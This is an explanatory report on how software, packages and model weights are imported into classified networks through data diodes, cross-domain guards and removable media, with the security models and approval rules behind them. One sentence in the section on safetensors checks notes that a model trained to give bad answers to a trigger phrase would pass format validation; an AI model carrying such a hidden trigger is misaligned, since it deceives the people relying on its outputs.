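# Importing software into classified networks: cross-domain solutions, removable media and package mirrors

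## Classified networks and the ways software enters them

A classified network is one that a government reserves for information whose disclosure would damage national security. Governments cut these networks off from the internet, and often from one another, but the people who work on them still need software from outside, such as source code, Python packages, containers and, increasingly, the weights of machine learning models. The command a programmer would normally use to download a package fails on a classified network because the computer has no route to the public server, so someone has to bring the software in.

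### Domains, sides and gaps

The basic unit is the security domain, a set of systems run at one classification level under one policy and one authority. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) sets out the usual terms for comparing two domains. The more trusted one, normally the more highly classified, is the high side, and the other is the low side. The internet counts as a domain with no defined policy, so it is the low side relative to any other domain. An import moves data from the low side to the high side, and an export moves it the other way.

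An enclave is a separately protected group of computers inside a domain, such as a part of a Secret network that only Australian citizens may use. It relies on the surrounding domain for much of its security, so an intruder in the larger network has already got past some of the enclave's protection.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, data still enters and leaves air-gapped systems on removable media or through approved transfer systems, and anyone who carries a USB stick across bridges the gap while the stick is in use.

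The American networks are the standard examples. NIPRNet carries unclassified military traffic, SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. CSIAC, an information centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense, describes the three as isolated domains and adds that isolation creates a problem, because classified information is useless if decision-makers cannot see it.

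Cloud computing has added a second set of labels. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines "Impact Levels" for commercial clouds that hold military data. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems. Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified information up to Secret. Other policies govern anything above Secret.

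For someone who wants a Python package, the important difference is between IL5 and IL6. Military users reach an IL5 cloud through NIPRNet, which has guarded access points to the internet. They reach an IL6 cloud through SIPRNet or other approved circuits. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes such a cloud as a closed, self-contained SIPRNet enclave in which even the management systems connect only to SIPRNet. DISA nonetheless expects the provider to build it as an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial service, so whenever the commercial service changes, the provider has to import the change into the enclave to keep the copy close.

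### Three routes across

A data diode is a network link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common design has an optical transmitter at one end of a fibre, a receiver at the other, and no return fibre. When the diode runs from a less classified network to a more classified one, files can enter the more classified network but secrets cannot leave over that link. The sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived. Ordinary downloads use a protocol that requires acknowledgements, so a diode needs equipment on each side to end the normal connection and resend the data in a form that requires no reply. A diode does not inspect the data, so malware can pass through it too.

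A cross-domain solution (CDS) is an approved system that passes or blocks data between domains by a fixed policy. Its core component, the guard, inspects each item and allows or blocks it. By default a CDS blocks everything. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a one-way CDS typically consists of a diode with filtering equipment around it, and a two-way CDS should have physically separate upward and downward paths.

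One American example is ISSE, which the Air Force Research Laboratory maintains and whose first version dates from 1988. CSIAC reports that around 2015 ISSE could transfer more than 140 file types, with filters for viruses, malicious code, file type and digital signature. When a filter catches a file, the system moves it from the queue to a human reviewer's inbox. CSIAC's examples of file types are office documents, images, video, databases and chat, which fairly reflect what the designers had in mind. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a risk assessment for one use of a CDS does not carry over to another, so adding software to such a list requires a new assessment as well as a change of settings. The system itself must also have approval.

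British usage of "cross domain" is changing. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats the term as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in data flows, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* adds that the agency now describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and that it is retiring its older design patterns for import and export. The pipeline model suits software better than the single-appliance model because several of the checks on a package happen well away from any guard.

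The third route is removable media. A data transfer agent, who is trained and authorised for the job, follows set procedures to write a disc or drive on the low side and read it on the high side. The connection lasts only as long as the transfer, which gives an attacker less opportunity, and a drive can hold a lot of data, which matters for larger imports. However, the Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that without added controls, removable media lacks the content filtering, detailed audit and origin checks that a CDS provides.

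### What crosses, and what can execute

Source code is text that does nothing until someone compiles or runs it. But installing a package can be enough to run code, because a Python package in source form may include a build script that runs on the user's machine before the package is used.

A wheel is the standard ready-to-install file format for Python packages. Installing one mostly means unpacking an archive into the right folders, and its code runs later, when a program loads the package. Many wheels for machine learning contain readable Python as well as compiled machine code, which a reviewer cannot simply read through.

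A container image is a layered archive made to be run. It holds a program with the libraries and settings it needs, often including much of an operating system.

Whether a checkpoint, the saved numerical weights of a model, is harmless depends on its format. The traditional format of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, relies on a Python mechanism called pickle, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as the file loads. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Using those numbers still requires code to run the model, and some models come with their own code.

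Three of the four kinds are programs by nature and the fourth may be one, which rules out a defence that works well for documents. Where possible, the Australian Cyber Security Centre prefers neutralising a file to scanning it. The cross-domain solution converts the file into another format that keeps the meaning but changes the underlying bytes, which tends to destroy anything hidden there. A report is still usable after conversion, but a compiled library generally is not. Even a harmless change of one byte alters the library's digest, the short fingerprint by which the recipient checks that the file is the original. Software therefore has to cross unchanged, including any malicious code, so protection depends on inspection and on trust in where the software came from.

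### The path of one package

When a researcher on a Secret network asks for the current version of PyTorch, the software goes through eight stages: fetch, scan, approve, pack, cross, verify, publish and install. Sites may merge some stages or change their order, but the work of each must still be done.

Someone on the low side downloads the wheel and all its dependencies. PyTorch on Linux has well over a dozen, including GPU libraries of hundreds of megabytes each. The wheels must match the Python version, operating system and processor inside the enclave, which may differ from those of the machine doing the download. A mistake here causes no trouble until the last stage.

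The files then go through scanners. Wheels and container images are archives, so the scanner has to unpack them and examine each file inside, and even a clean result may not mean much. OPSWAT, which sells inspection products, describes a customer under the British framework that needed behavioural inspection, in which the system runs patches, installers and scripts and monitors what they do, because static scanning could not show how they would act once inside. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the technical point is sound. These tests have to run where hostile code can do no harm, and OPSWAT describes using isolated inspection areas. When staff import data manually, the Australian control *ISM-1778* requires them to quarantine anything that fails a security check until someone has reviewed it and decided whether to release it.

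A false alarm on any one dependency can hold up the whole package. If each of twenty dependencies had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. The 2 percent is only for illustration, but small error rates cause frequent delays when dependency lists are long.

A security officer, or whoever holds the authority at that site, decides whether to approve the request by weighing the scan results, the software's origin, its known vulnerabilities and the researcher's need for it. They can refuse outright, but more often the request probably sits in a queue. It is doubtful how much this review adds to the scan. Writing about human review in transfer systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre observes that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can do worse as the data gets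 more verbose or more frequent. Both conditions apply to a request for twenty packages with thousands of files between them.

The import team next packs the approved files into a bundle, a set of files that cross together, and adds a manifest, a signed list of the files and their digests. According to CSIAC, ISSE limits each file to just under 2 gigabytes. Many wheels fit within that limit, but large checkpoints exceed it many times over. From January 2015, ISSE had an add-on that splits a large file into pieces, sends them in parallel and rebuilds the original on the far side.

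The crossing can go wrong in different ways depending on the route. A diode may drop data without anyone on the low side noticing. A guard may reject a file type that its policy does not list. It may also react to the amount of data, since the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants a CDS to monitor the size and volume of traffic and act when they pass set thresholds. With removable media, the bundle waits until an authorised person is free. Many sites could also send bundles on a schedule. The time between scheduled crossings is the import cycle, and a package that misses one crossing waits a full cycle for the next.

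On the high side, staff or an automatic process verifies the bundle by recomputing each digest, comparing it with the manifest and checking the signature. They may also scan everything again. A mismatch leads to rejection, and because the high side cannot request the file again over a one-way link, a person has to arrange a second attempt. A match proves that the files are the ones the import team packed, but not that they were safe to begin with.

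An administrator then publishes the files on a package mirror, a server inside the enclave that gives users copies of public packages. The administrator can hold back a new version, for instance if it would break other people's work.

Finally, the researcher runs the ordinary install command, which now points to the mirror. The installation fails if the import team missed a dependency or chose a wheel for the wrong Python version. Even if it succeeds, the package will not work if the enclave's graphics drivers are too old for it, and local security software may block the new code. If a fix needs another file from outside, the process starts again at the first stage.

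### Malware coming in, secrets going out

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), an earlier edition of the same guide, distinguishes two dangers in a crossing between domains. Someone on the low side may get malicious content up to the high side, where it threatens the integrity and availability of the systems. Someone on the high side may accidentally or deliberately let data leak down, which threatens confidentiality. The 2019 edition also lists a combination of the two, in which malware goes up to send secrets back down.

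Imports and exports need different filters. Equipment checks data entering a classified network for malicious code and data leaving it for classified content. Logiq, a British supplier of import and export systems, likewise says that the security problem changes with the direction, even though the two directions look like one technical gate.

The main danger of an import is that it brings in malicious code. It can also let classified data out, but only where a way out exists, such as the downward path of a two-way CDS or a drive that someone carries back to the low side and reuses. Even a list of requested packages, sent from high to low, gives some idea of what the enclave is working on. With every way out closed, malicious code can still delete data or quietly corrupt the results of an experiment.

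### The question of pace

Classified networks already run commercial models, so it is somewhat urgent to know whether these routes can keep pace with machine learning research, and at what risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the Pentagon uses leading commercial models on its classified systems and had moved about 90 percent of that work from one supplier to others. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, argued for keeping several suppliers, saying that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week". Michael was defending a purchasing policy and offered no measurements, but if his remark is roughly right, a monthly import cycle could deliver a model that had already lost its lead.

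Slow imports are only one reason government users fall behind. An unnamed official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a commercial model as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, including a way to build agents. GenAI.mil is an unclassified platform, so an air gap was not the obstacle.

At several of the eight stages, sites trade speed against risk. A site that shortens its scans or approves whole groups of packages in advance gets software sooner but examines each item less closely. How much risk this adds depends on how much the checks catch.

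The public evidence is uneven. Formal theory and official design rules set out what a crossing should guarantee. Written procedures and reports of past infections cover removable media. Researchers have measured one-way links and tested scanners in laboratories, and the makers of mirror software document how their tools work. News outlets and suppliers report actual deployments, though the suppliers usually have a commercial interest. Some figures can be calculated from known file sizes and link speeds. Settling the matter would require operational data on how long approvals take at a working site, how often guards reject software, and how many packages cross in a month. Much of that data is not public.

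## Cross-domain solutions: what theory guarantees and how they are approved

The formal theory of moving data between classified systems dates from the 1970s, when the US Air Force funded research on computers that could hold information at several classification levels at once. Two models from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, still describe most clearly what an import does. The Bell–LaPadula model allows imports because it protects only secrecy, while the Biba model forbids them to protect integrity.

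### Secrecy and integrity

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published their model in 1973. Every file and every running program has a secrecy level, and programs must obey two rules. Writing L(p) for the level of program p and L(f) for the level of file f:

- p may read f only if L(f) ≤ L(p)
- p may write to f only if L(p) ≤ L(f)

Engineers shorten this to "no read up, no write down". The write rule is meant to stop malware running in a Secret session, which can read Secret files, from copying them into an Unclassified file. Information therefore only moves upward, whatever the software does.

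Kenneth Biba turned the construction upside down in 1977 to protect integrity, meaning how far people can rely on data and software. With I for integrity level, Biba's strict policy is:

- p may read f only if I(p) ≤ I(f)
- p may write to f only if I(f) ≤ I(p)

Almost anyone can publish a wheel on the public Python package index, so the index ranks lowest for integrity as well as for secrecy. A Secret network ranks higher for secrecy, and also for integrity because people make decisions based on its machines' output. To import a wheel, either a low-side program writes it into the Secret network or a high-side program reads it from outside. Bell–LaPadula permits both methods, but Biba forbids them because the first is writing up and the second is reading down.

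| Transfer | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
| Import, low to high | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Export, high to low | Forbidden | Allowed |

A data diode uses hardware to enforce the rules in the secrecy column, but it does nothing to enforce those in the integrity column. With no return fibre, malware on the high side cannot write down to the low side over that link, whatever else it takes over. Even allowing acknowledgements would break the secrecy rule, because malware could encode a secret in their timing. This secrecy guarantee is unusually strong because it does not depend on correct software, but it covers only that link, not the drives that people carry past it.

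Whether Biba's model permits an import depends on integrity labels, which people assign. A security officer who approves PyTorch for a Secret network in effect raises its integrity level, so the import then satisfies the model's rules. The hard part is deciding who may raise a label and on what grounds. Bell and LaPadula faced a similar problem with confidentiality, because useful systems sometimes have to release information to lower levels. They exempted a few "trusted subjects" from the write rule, meaning programs that someone had examined and found not to abuse the privilege. An import needs a similar exemption in Biba's model, so a trusted person or program has to judge the content.

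Biba also described a less strict policy, the low-water mark, under which a program may read anything but drops to the integrity level of the least trustworthy data it has read. On a research network, a workstation that installed a public package would drop to the internet's integrity level and could no longer write to anything at a higher level. A site could approximate this policy by keeping experimental software in a separate enclave. But the enclave's results would carry the same low label, and people would eventually want to use them in higher-integrity work.

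David Clark and David Wilson came closer to describing what a guard does in a 1987 paper on commercial systems. In their model, a procedure that accepts untrusted input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, and must do so correctly for every possible value. This requirement limits a fully trustworthy guard to kinds of data for which someone can write a complete check.

### Inside a guard

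A guard first has to create a protocol break, meaning that the sender never deals directly with the receiver. *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, from the British supplier Nexor, describes doing this with two machines, a catcher and a thrower. The catcher accepts an ordinary network connection from the sending system, extracts the payload and hands it to the thrower, which opens a new connection to the receiving system. An attack hidden in the network protocol, such as a malformed header, stops at the catcher. Attackers may still break into the catcher and from there tamper with the payload or attack the thrower. For one-way flows, Nexor suggests a data diode, which at least keeps the attacker from seeing the results.

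ISSE, the Air Force guard from the previous section, has a proxy server on each side that handles email, web traffic and file transfers, so the guard component never handles them itself. Installers set up a separate path for each direction, and CSIAC reports that each path can have its own security policy.

The payload still needs judging. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre worked out an influential method in its pattern for safely importing data. Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from a company that sells file-rebuilding software, reduces the pattern to three requirements: turn complex formats into simple ones, verify the syntax and meaning of the simple version, and prevent active code such as macros from running at the destination. In Glasswall's own implementation a PDF goes through five steps:

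1. Software on the low side checks the file against the PDF specification and rebuilds it without active content.
2. The software converts the result into a plain structured format such as XML.
3. A hardware checker at the boundary verifies the syntax of the XML. The checker is typically an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its maker can configure.
4. Software on the high side converts the XML back into a PDF.
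5. That software rebuilds the PDF once more before delivery.

Most of the protection comes from separating conversion from checking. PDF is so complex that programs that read it have bugs a crafted file can exploit, so the designer assumes that an attacker may take over the converter. The checker receives only the simple version, and a program that reads a simple format can be small enough to get right. A compromised converter can still send a document with false content, but it should not be able to get a malformed one past the checker.

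A format is simple in this sense if a checker can validate each record on its own and if the depth of nesting and every length are bounded. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), gives examples of such checks in its security manual. Numeric fields should hold only digits, other fields should keep to a defined character set and length, and XML should match a strict schema. For networks at Confidential and above, the GCSB requires agencies to validate all data that passes through a content filter and to block whatever fails.

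These are mostly checks of syntax. A check of meaning tests whether well-formed data makes sense. For example, the date 31/02/2026 is correctly formatted but doesn't exist.

Everfox, another supplier, says its software extracts a description of the incoming PDF, discards the original at once and builds a new file from the description. The company claims that this removes even attacks nobody has seen before, because no data goes unchecked. That overstates the protection, because the new file carries whatever the description carries, including a false figure in a table or text that triggers a bug in the reader's software. Rebuilding still has an advantage over scanning because it does not depend on recognising an attack.

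Release and logging come last. A file that passes goes to its destination, and one that fails goes to a person or a holding area. ISSE can require one reviewer or two, and an optional component collects its audit records in near real time. If the maintainers of a public package later announce that one version was malicious, staff can check these records to see whether that version ever crossed into the classified network.

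### Why programs resist the treatment

Content rebuilding works well for photographs because any grid of pixel values is a harmless picture. The converter decodes the image, and the checker confirms that a picture of 1,000 by 800 pixels in three colours has exactly 2.4 million values. The rebuilder can also change the colours slightly to destroy a hidden message without spoiling the photograph. Tables can be rebuilt in much the same way, as long as their cells hold only numbers and plain text, not macros.

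The pattern removes active code, but when a researcher requests a program, the active code is what they want. A converter could parse a compiled library into XML, and a checker could confirm that its headers and sections were in order, but the machine instructions would pass through unchanged. A cleverer converter might rewrite the instructions while preserving what they do, which would also preserve any malicious behaviour. Glasswall advertises the transfer of binaries and of automated build pipelines among its functions, and says that its engine can break binary files into simple formats. However, the worked examples in its brochure are documents, and the brochure gives no results for executable code.

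A file that cannot survive conversion can still cross inside a simple wrapper. The sender wraps the file, the hardware checks the wrapper, and software on the far side extracts the file. Glasswall points out that someone must then verify the unwrapped file behind the gateway, and that departments fall back on detection to do so. The company sells an alternative, but its criticism is fair, because the hardware checks only the wrapper's syntax and not a wheel or container image inside it.

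No test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Suppose a perfect tester existed for one bad act, deleting the user's files, and could correctly determine whether running any given program would ever delete them. Take any calculation that does not itself touch the files, and write a program that runs the calculation to the end and then deletes everything. This program deletes the files only if the calculation finishes, so the tester would also determine whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every calculation, so the perfect tester cannot exist. Henry Rice extended the argument in 1953 to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack.

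A real computer has finite memory, so a tester could in principle run through every state. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

Rice's theorem allows tests that work on many programs, and one-sided tests that reject anything they cannot prove safe. A one-sided test would suit a guard, which blocks by default, but a large machine learning library full of compiled code would almost never pass it. The theorem also allows someone to prove a property of one particular program. It does not apply to data formats in which nothing executes, where a complete check may be quite easy.

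Checkpoints benefit from that last exception when they come in the safetensors format. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. A guard can check all of this by arithmetic. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must occupy 33,554,432 bytes, and the blocks must fill the rest of the file without gaps or overlaps. Weights also tolerate small changes, as pictures do, and engineers routinely round them to lower precision with little effect on the model. Rounding would destroy many messages hidden in the last digits, although the file would then no longer match its publisher's digest. No format check can establish how the model will behave. A model trained to give bad answers to a certain phrase could still pass, because the numbers in its file would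 all be valid.

### Trusting where software came from

If nobody can determine what a program will do by inspecting it, the import team must decide whether to admit it based on who made it and how. In Biba's terms, the team raises the software's integrity label because of that history.

A digital signature is the simplest evidence. The publisher computes the file's digest and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or competent, and it is reliable only while the private key stays secret. Isolation makes this problem slightly worse, because news of a stolen key may spread on the internet within hours, but an enclave will keep accepting the key until someone brings in the news, perhaps a full import cycle later.

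Reproducible builds address another weak point, the machine that compiles the source code. If several parties compile the same source and get byte-identical files, an attacker would have to corrupt all of their machines in the same way to insert malicious code. Developers first have to remove all accidental differences, such as those caused by timestamps, file order and compiler versions. Where that works, a reviewer can read the source and know that the compiled file corresponds to it. Ken Thompson showed the limit of this in 1984 with a compiler that inserted a backdoor into programs whose source code was clean. Builders who all used that compiler would get identical files containing the same backdoor.

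A provenance record is a signed statement of the source, build system and settings that produced a file. The import team can use it to require, for instance, that a package be built from its project's public repository by a known build service. The record lets a checker notice when a genuine key has signed a file from an unexpected place, which a bare signature would not reveal.

The backdoor in xz, a compression library that much of Linux depends on, shows the value and limits of these methods. In 2024, a developer who had spent about two years gaining the project's trust released versions containing the backdoor. The signatures were genuine because the developer was a maintainer. But part of the attack was a script that was in the release archives and not in the public source repository, so a rule requiring the two to match would have flagged it. If the attacker had put everything in the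 repository, checking origin alone would not have helped.

Logiq lists source validation as an import control, along with scanning, quarantine, manual inspection and testing in a separate environment. For software, that order of priority seems about right, as long as origin is only one of several checks. ISSE can already filter on digital signatures, so trusting software by its origin doesn't require a new kind of guard. However, someone has to decide which publishers to trust, and a machine learning environment may depend on hundreds of them.

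### Who approves a cross-domain solution in the United States

The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for protecting the American government's classified systems. Its National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO) sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office also advises agencies' chief information officers and collects intelligence on threats to the equipment.

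*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a presentation from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, dates the NCDSMO's formal start to February 2019, although it had been operating since 2017. Its national authority comes from the White House's *Memorandum on Improving the Cybersecurity of National Security, Department of Defense* (2022), known as NSM-8. The memorandum requires agencies to secure their cross-domain solutions and lets the NSA order them to act against specific threats, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time.

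The NCDSMO calls its design requirements "Raise the Bar". The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) attributes the need for them to deficiencies in how past cross-domain solutions were developed, deployed and used, and traces the present strategy to November 2017. Raise the Bar applies to every CDS that the US government operates or sells abroad. Suppliers usually summarise its rules for filters with the acronym RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. Two different filters should examine the same data, so that a bug in one is not enough to let prohibited data through, and data should have no way around them. Much of this goes back to a 1972 report for the Air Force by James Anderson, who asked for a checking mechanism that programs could not avoid or tamper with, and that was small enough to test completely.

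Outsiders cannot read the full requirements, because the NCDSMO keeps its library on restricted government sites. Adam says the office updates them annually, but the edition in that October 2024 presentation was version 4.1, from July 2022. According to *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* by Owl Cyber Defense, which makes the equipment, assessment draws not only on Raise the Bar but also on the government's general risk management framework and a set of controls written specifically for cross-domain solutions.

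A product that passes the testing programme can join the baseline list of approved solutions, which the Army says is on SIPRNet. Under the Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), usually cited as DoD Instruction 8540.01, a military organisation must use a listed product if one meets its need. It should consider its own installation or new technology only when no shared enterprise service fits. An organisation needs a letter of exception to operate an unlisted CDS, and owners must replace ageing products within an agreed period. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for networks that handle the most sensitive Top Secret intelligence.

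Approval of a product does not bring permission to connect it. The Army's memorandum shows how many people have to agree to one installation that handles Secret and below:

1. The unit submits a request, signed by a colonel or civilian of equal grade who can commit the money.
2. The Army's cross-domain office validates the need and sponsors the request.
3. Two Defense Department bodies, a cybersecurity working group and a senior risk committee, approve the use.
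4. One official grants authority to operate the system, accepting the risk of running it.
5. Another official grants authority to connect it to the network.

The owner may not buy the equipment until the department-level approval in step 3 is granted. A unit that wants its own point-to-point installation instead of a shared service must also get an exemption from the Army's chief information security officer. The process is simpler for vehicles because the Army can approve the CDS for one type of platform, such as the Abrams tank, and keep a single record for all vehicles of that type.

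Laboratory assessment can show only that a particular version of a product, configured in a particular way, met the requirements in force at the time. Those requirements can include passing every file through the filters, but not recognising every malicious program, because by Rice's theorem no filter can do that. The site decision is a judgement in which officials, under Instruction 8540.01, balance operational need against risk. Approval of a CDS therefore means that a senior official has accepted its remaining risk. Anyone importing Python packages through it still has to check how well its filters handle them.

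### What is in force in 2026

The American instruction, 8540.01, still refers throughout to the Unified Cross Domain Services Management Office, which the NCDSMO replaced. Its last revision, in August 2017, was administrative. Both the Army memorandum and Adam's presentation treated the instruction as the governing policy in 2024. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec now marks the May 2015 edition as inactive without giving a reason, but this is weak evidence of a cancellation because the 2017 revision may simply have replaced that edition. The instruction therefore appears to have been in force in late 2024, but its status in 2026 needs to be checked with the Department of Defense. Technical requirements have changed faster than the instruction. According to Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar*, NSM-8 required agencies to report their progress towards those requirements and any funding shortages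 that held them back.

Britain's NCSC used to measure products against 13 security principles. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* explained that each principle set out a protection against one type of attack, and that assessors were to apply them all to a specific use. In May 2026 the agency published six design principles for whole architectures. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the NCSC no longer recommends the old principles for new end-to-end designs. Digital Watch notes that they are still used in product testing for now. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes a recent example of such testing, on a British cross-domain platform.

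The import pattern of transforming, verifying and rebuilding is also being phased out, and as of May 2026 the NCSC had promised its successors but not yet delivered them. The reasoning behind the pattern still holds, though. The new guidance assumes attackers who can find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about, and a scanner that looks for known malware is a weak defence against them.

New Zealand has the most explicit rules of the four countries. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) requires a CDS wherever a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network connects to any other network, and the CDS itself takes the highest classification of the networks it joins. Agencies may not let data flow directly from a Secret network to an unclassified one. That control covers only outward flow, but the stated reason for it rules out any direct link between a highly classified system and the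 internet, and requires the connection to pass through a network of lesser classification. A Python package bound for a Secret network would therefore have to cross at least twice and queue each time.

The same document states that gateways of this kind generally carry only highly structured formal messages. According to theory, a guard can check such messages well, but a container image is very unlike them.

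The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) lists a somewhat wider range of uses for a CDS, including fixed-format messages, business files going into and out of isolated systems, and bulk data going into a classified network. Software could plausibly come under either of the last two. Australia and New Zealand both want separate upward and downward paths in a two-way gateway. New Zealand goes further at Confidential and above, where separate paths are compulsory and each needs its own diode and equipment.

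The two countries also differ over format checks, although their rules apply to different routes. GCSB requires content filters to validate formats. Australia used to require format checks when staff imported data by hand to Secret and Top Secret systems, but it withdrew that rule in December 2022, according to ISM Control's *ISM-0658*, part of an unofficial copy of the Australian manual. It still requires manual imports to be scanned for malicious and active content, according to ISM Control's *ISM-0657*. The active-content scan suits software poorly, because it will always find active content in a wheel.

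New Zealand's cross-domain section also requires designated people to authorise every export and agencies to log it. It has no matching rule for imports, probably because secrecy comes first in a classified network, as it did for Bell and LaPadula.

### Adding a file type, and what approval costs

A site that wants to import Python wheels through a guard needs a filter for them, which first requires a specification of the format. An early question on Adam's checklist for anyone who may need a CDS is whether they have the specifications for their protocols and data formats. In ISSE, commercial software inspects Microsoft Office files and the system's own developers program the other filters, so a user with an unusual format can't transfer files in it until those developers write a filter.

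Developers can build a filter without writing it from scratch. Smooks (2021), an open-source data-processing project, proposes describing the file format in DFDL, a standard language for the layout of files, and letting general-purpose software do the parsing. Valid files go to their destination and invalid ones to a separate channel. The software processes each file as a stream, so size is less of an obstacle, and evaluators can examine its code because it is public. Bratus goes further in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and recommends generating the checking code from a formal model so that it provably carries out every check. DARPA's *Safe Documents* lists tools for doing this, including DaeDaLus, a format-definition language that can generate parsers free of memory errors.

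Hardware checkers are harder to change than software checkers, which is a problem when formats change often. *The Binary Verdict Engine*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, presents an FPGA-based checker for binary data that supports quick changes to the allowed format.

A wheel is a ZIP archive with fixed naming rules and an internal list of its files and their digests. Such a filter could confirm that the archive is well formed, that nothing in it would unpack outside its own folder, and that the digests match. These checks would stop attacks on the unpacking software and catch accidental damage, but they would not examine the compiled code inside.

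The filter then needs its own approval. In the United States, under Instruction 8540.01, an assessor examines new cross-domain technology for function and security, and a modified version of a listed product must be formally compared with the alternatives.

The official documents do not specify how long the process takes. The Army's memorandum sets no deadline for any of its approvals, and 8540.01 has a separate procedure for urgent operational needs, which suggests that the normal one can be too slow for them. Costs are also hard to determine. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* warned customers that the requirements would affect price and performance and would drive some suppliers out of the market, but it gave no figures. The company sells into that market and may have welcomed fewer rivals. Adam reports a strong push to move local installations to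 shared services, partly to reduce long-term costs.

Shared services spread the burden of approval over many users, but they tend to serve the most common needs first, which may not include those of research users. In *Birds of a Feather*, Bachicha (2022), who led cross-domain transfer at Sandia National Laboratories, told colleagues that the national laboratories have problems unlike those of the usual customer for cross-domain solutions. Developers at DISA, the military's network agency, were burning CDs until the agency announced approval for them to use a cross-domain solution (DISA, 2025).

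Some researchers could avoid importing software altogether. Adam says that the most common cross-domain product is the access type, which sends keystrokes and mouse movements down to a less classified network and brings back only a picture of the screen. A researcher on a Secret network could use it to run the newest PyTorch on an unclassified machine within minutes of its release. But the software stays on the less classified network, where it cannot access classified data.

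For those who do need the software inside, most of this approval is for opening a route. Once officials have authorised a path that accepts Python wheels, a new version of PyTorch should be able to use it without going back to the working group or the risk committee. Each new version still has to go through the filter and the reviewer behind it.

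## Removable media: required procedures and recorded infections

The rules for removable media mostly cover the people who carry files and the discs or drives they use, not the formats of incoming files. A site can therefore import software by hand, such as a Python wheel on a disc, long before it has a guard with a filter for that format.

### A manual import, step by step

Two American documents describe the procedure in most detail. The Department of Defense's *Joint Special Access Program (SAP) Implementation Guide (JSIG)* (2016) covers special access programs, which are classified projects with tighter limits on access than their classification level alone would bring. DCSA's *Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) covers classified systems run by contractors, which DCSA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, authorises. Their import rules are nearly identical.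 A combination of the two would take a package to a Secret network like this:

1. A researcher requests the package, and someone with authority approves the transfer.
2. A data transfer agent gets a blank disc or drive from the media custodian, who must be a different person, and scans it.
3. On the low side, the agent copies the files to the disc or drive and scans them for malware.
4. The agent makes it read-only, for instance by closing a write-once disc, and labels it. The standard American labels are green for Unclassified and red for Secret.
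5. On the high side, the agent tests the protection by trying to write to the disc or drive.
6. The agent scans the files again before loading them, if possible with a different company's scanner.
7. The agent copies the files into the network and completes the log.

DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* requires three signatures: a manager requests the authorisation, the agent accepts responsibility after training, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the procedures. In its manual, DCSA tells contractors to appoint as few agents as possible. This limits how many people could smuggle something in or out, but lengthens the wait for an available agent.

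The log records the date, the requester, each file's name, format and classification, and the source and destination systems. The Department of Defense guide adds the approver, and DCSA's manual adds the number of copies and the agent's name. If staff pack twenty wheels into one archive, a single line in the log could cover them all. The log would then be of little use for checking whether a bad version of one package ever crossed, unless staff also keep the archive's manifest.

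Neither document requires a particular medium, but the write test favours write-once discs. A disc or drive that fails the test takes the classification of the high side. Under a broader rule in DCSA's form, anything generated from a classified system carries that system's highest classification level until it has gone through the export procedure. A closed disc passes the test and can stay unclassified. The Department of Defense guide lets staff keep software discs in a separate cabinet as unclassified if they verified the write protection or the closed session when they used the discs in a classified computer.

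An ordinary USB drive without a write-protect switch must stay on the classified side after one use. A site that sent one in every working day would use up about 250 a year. Sites can't easily wipe and reuse the drives, because solid-state storage is hard to erase reliably. In March 2026 an industry representative told a government advisory committee that work on cleaning up solid-state drives after spills of classified data had stalled, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

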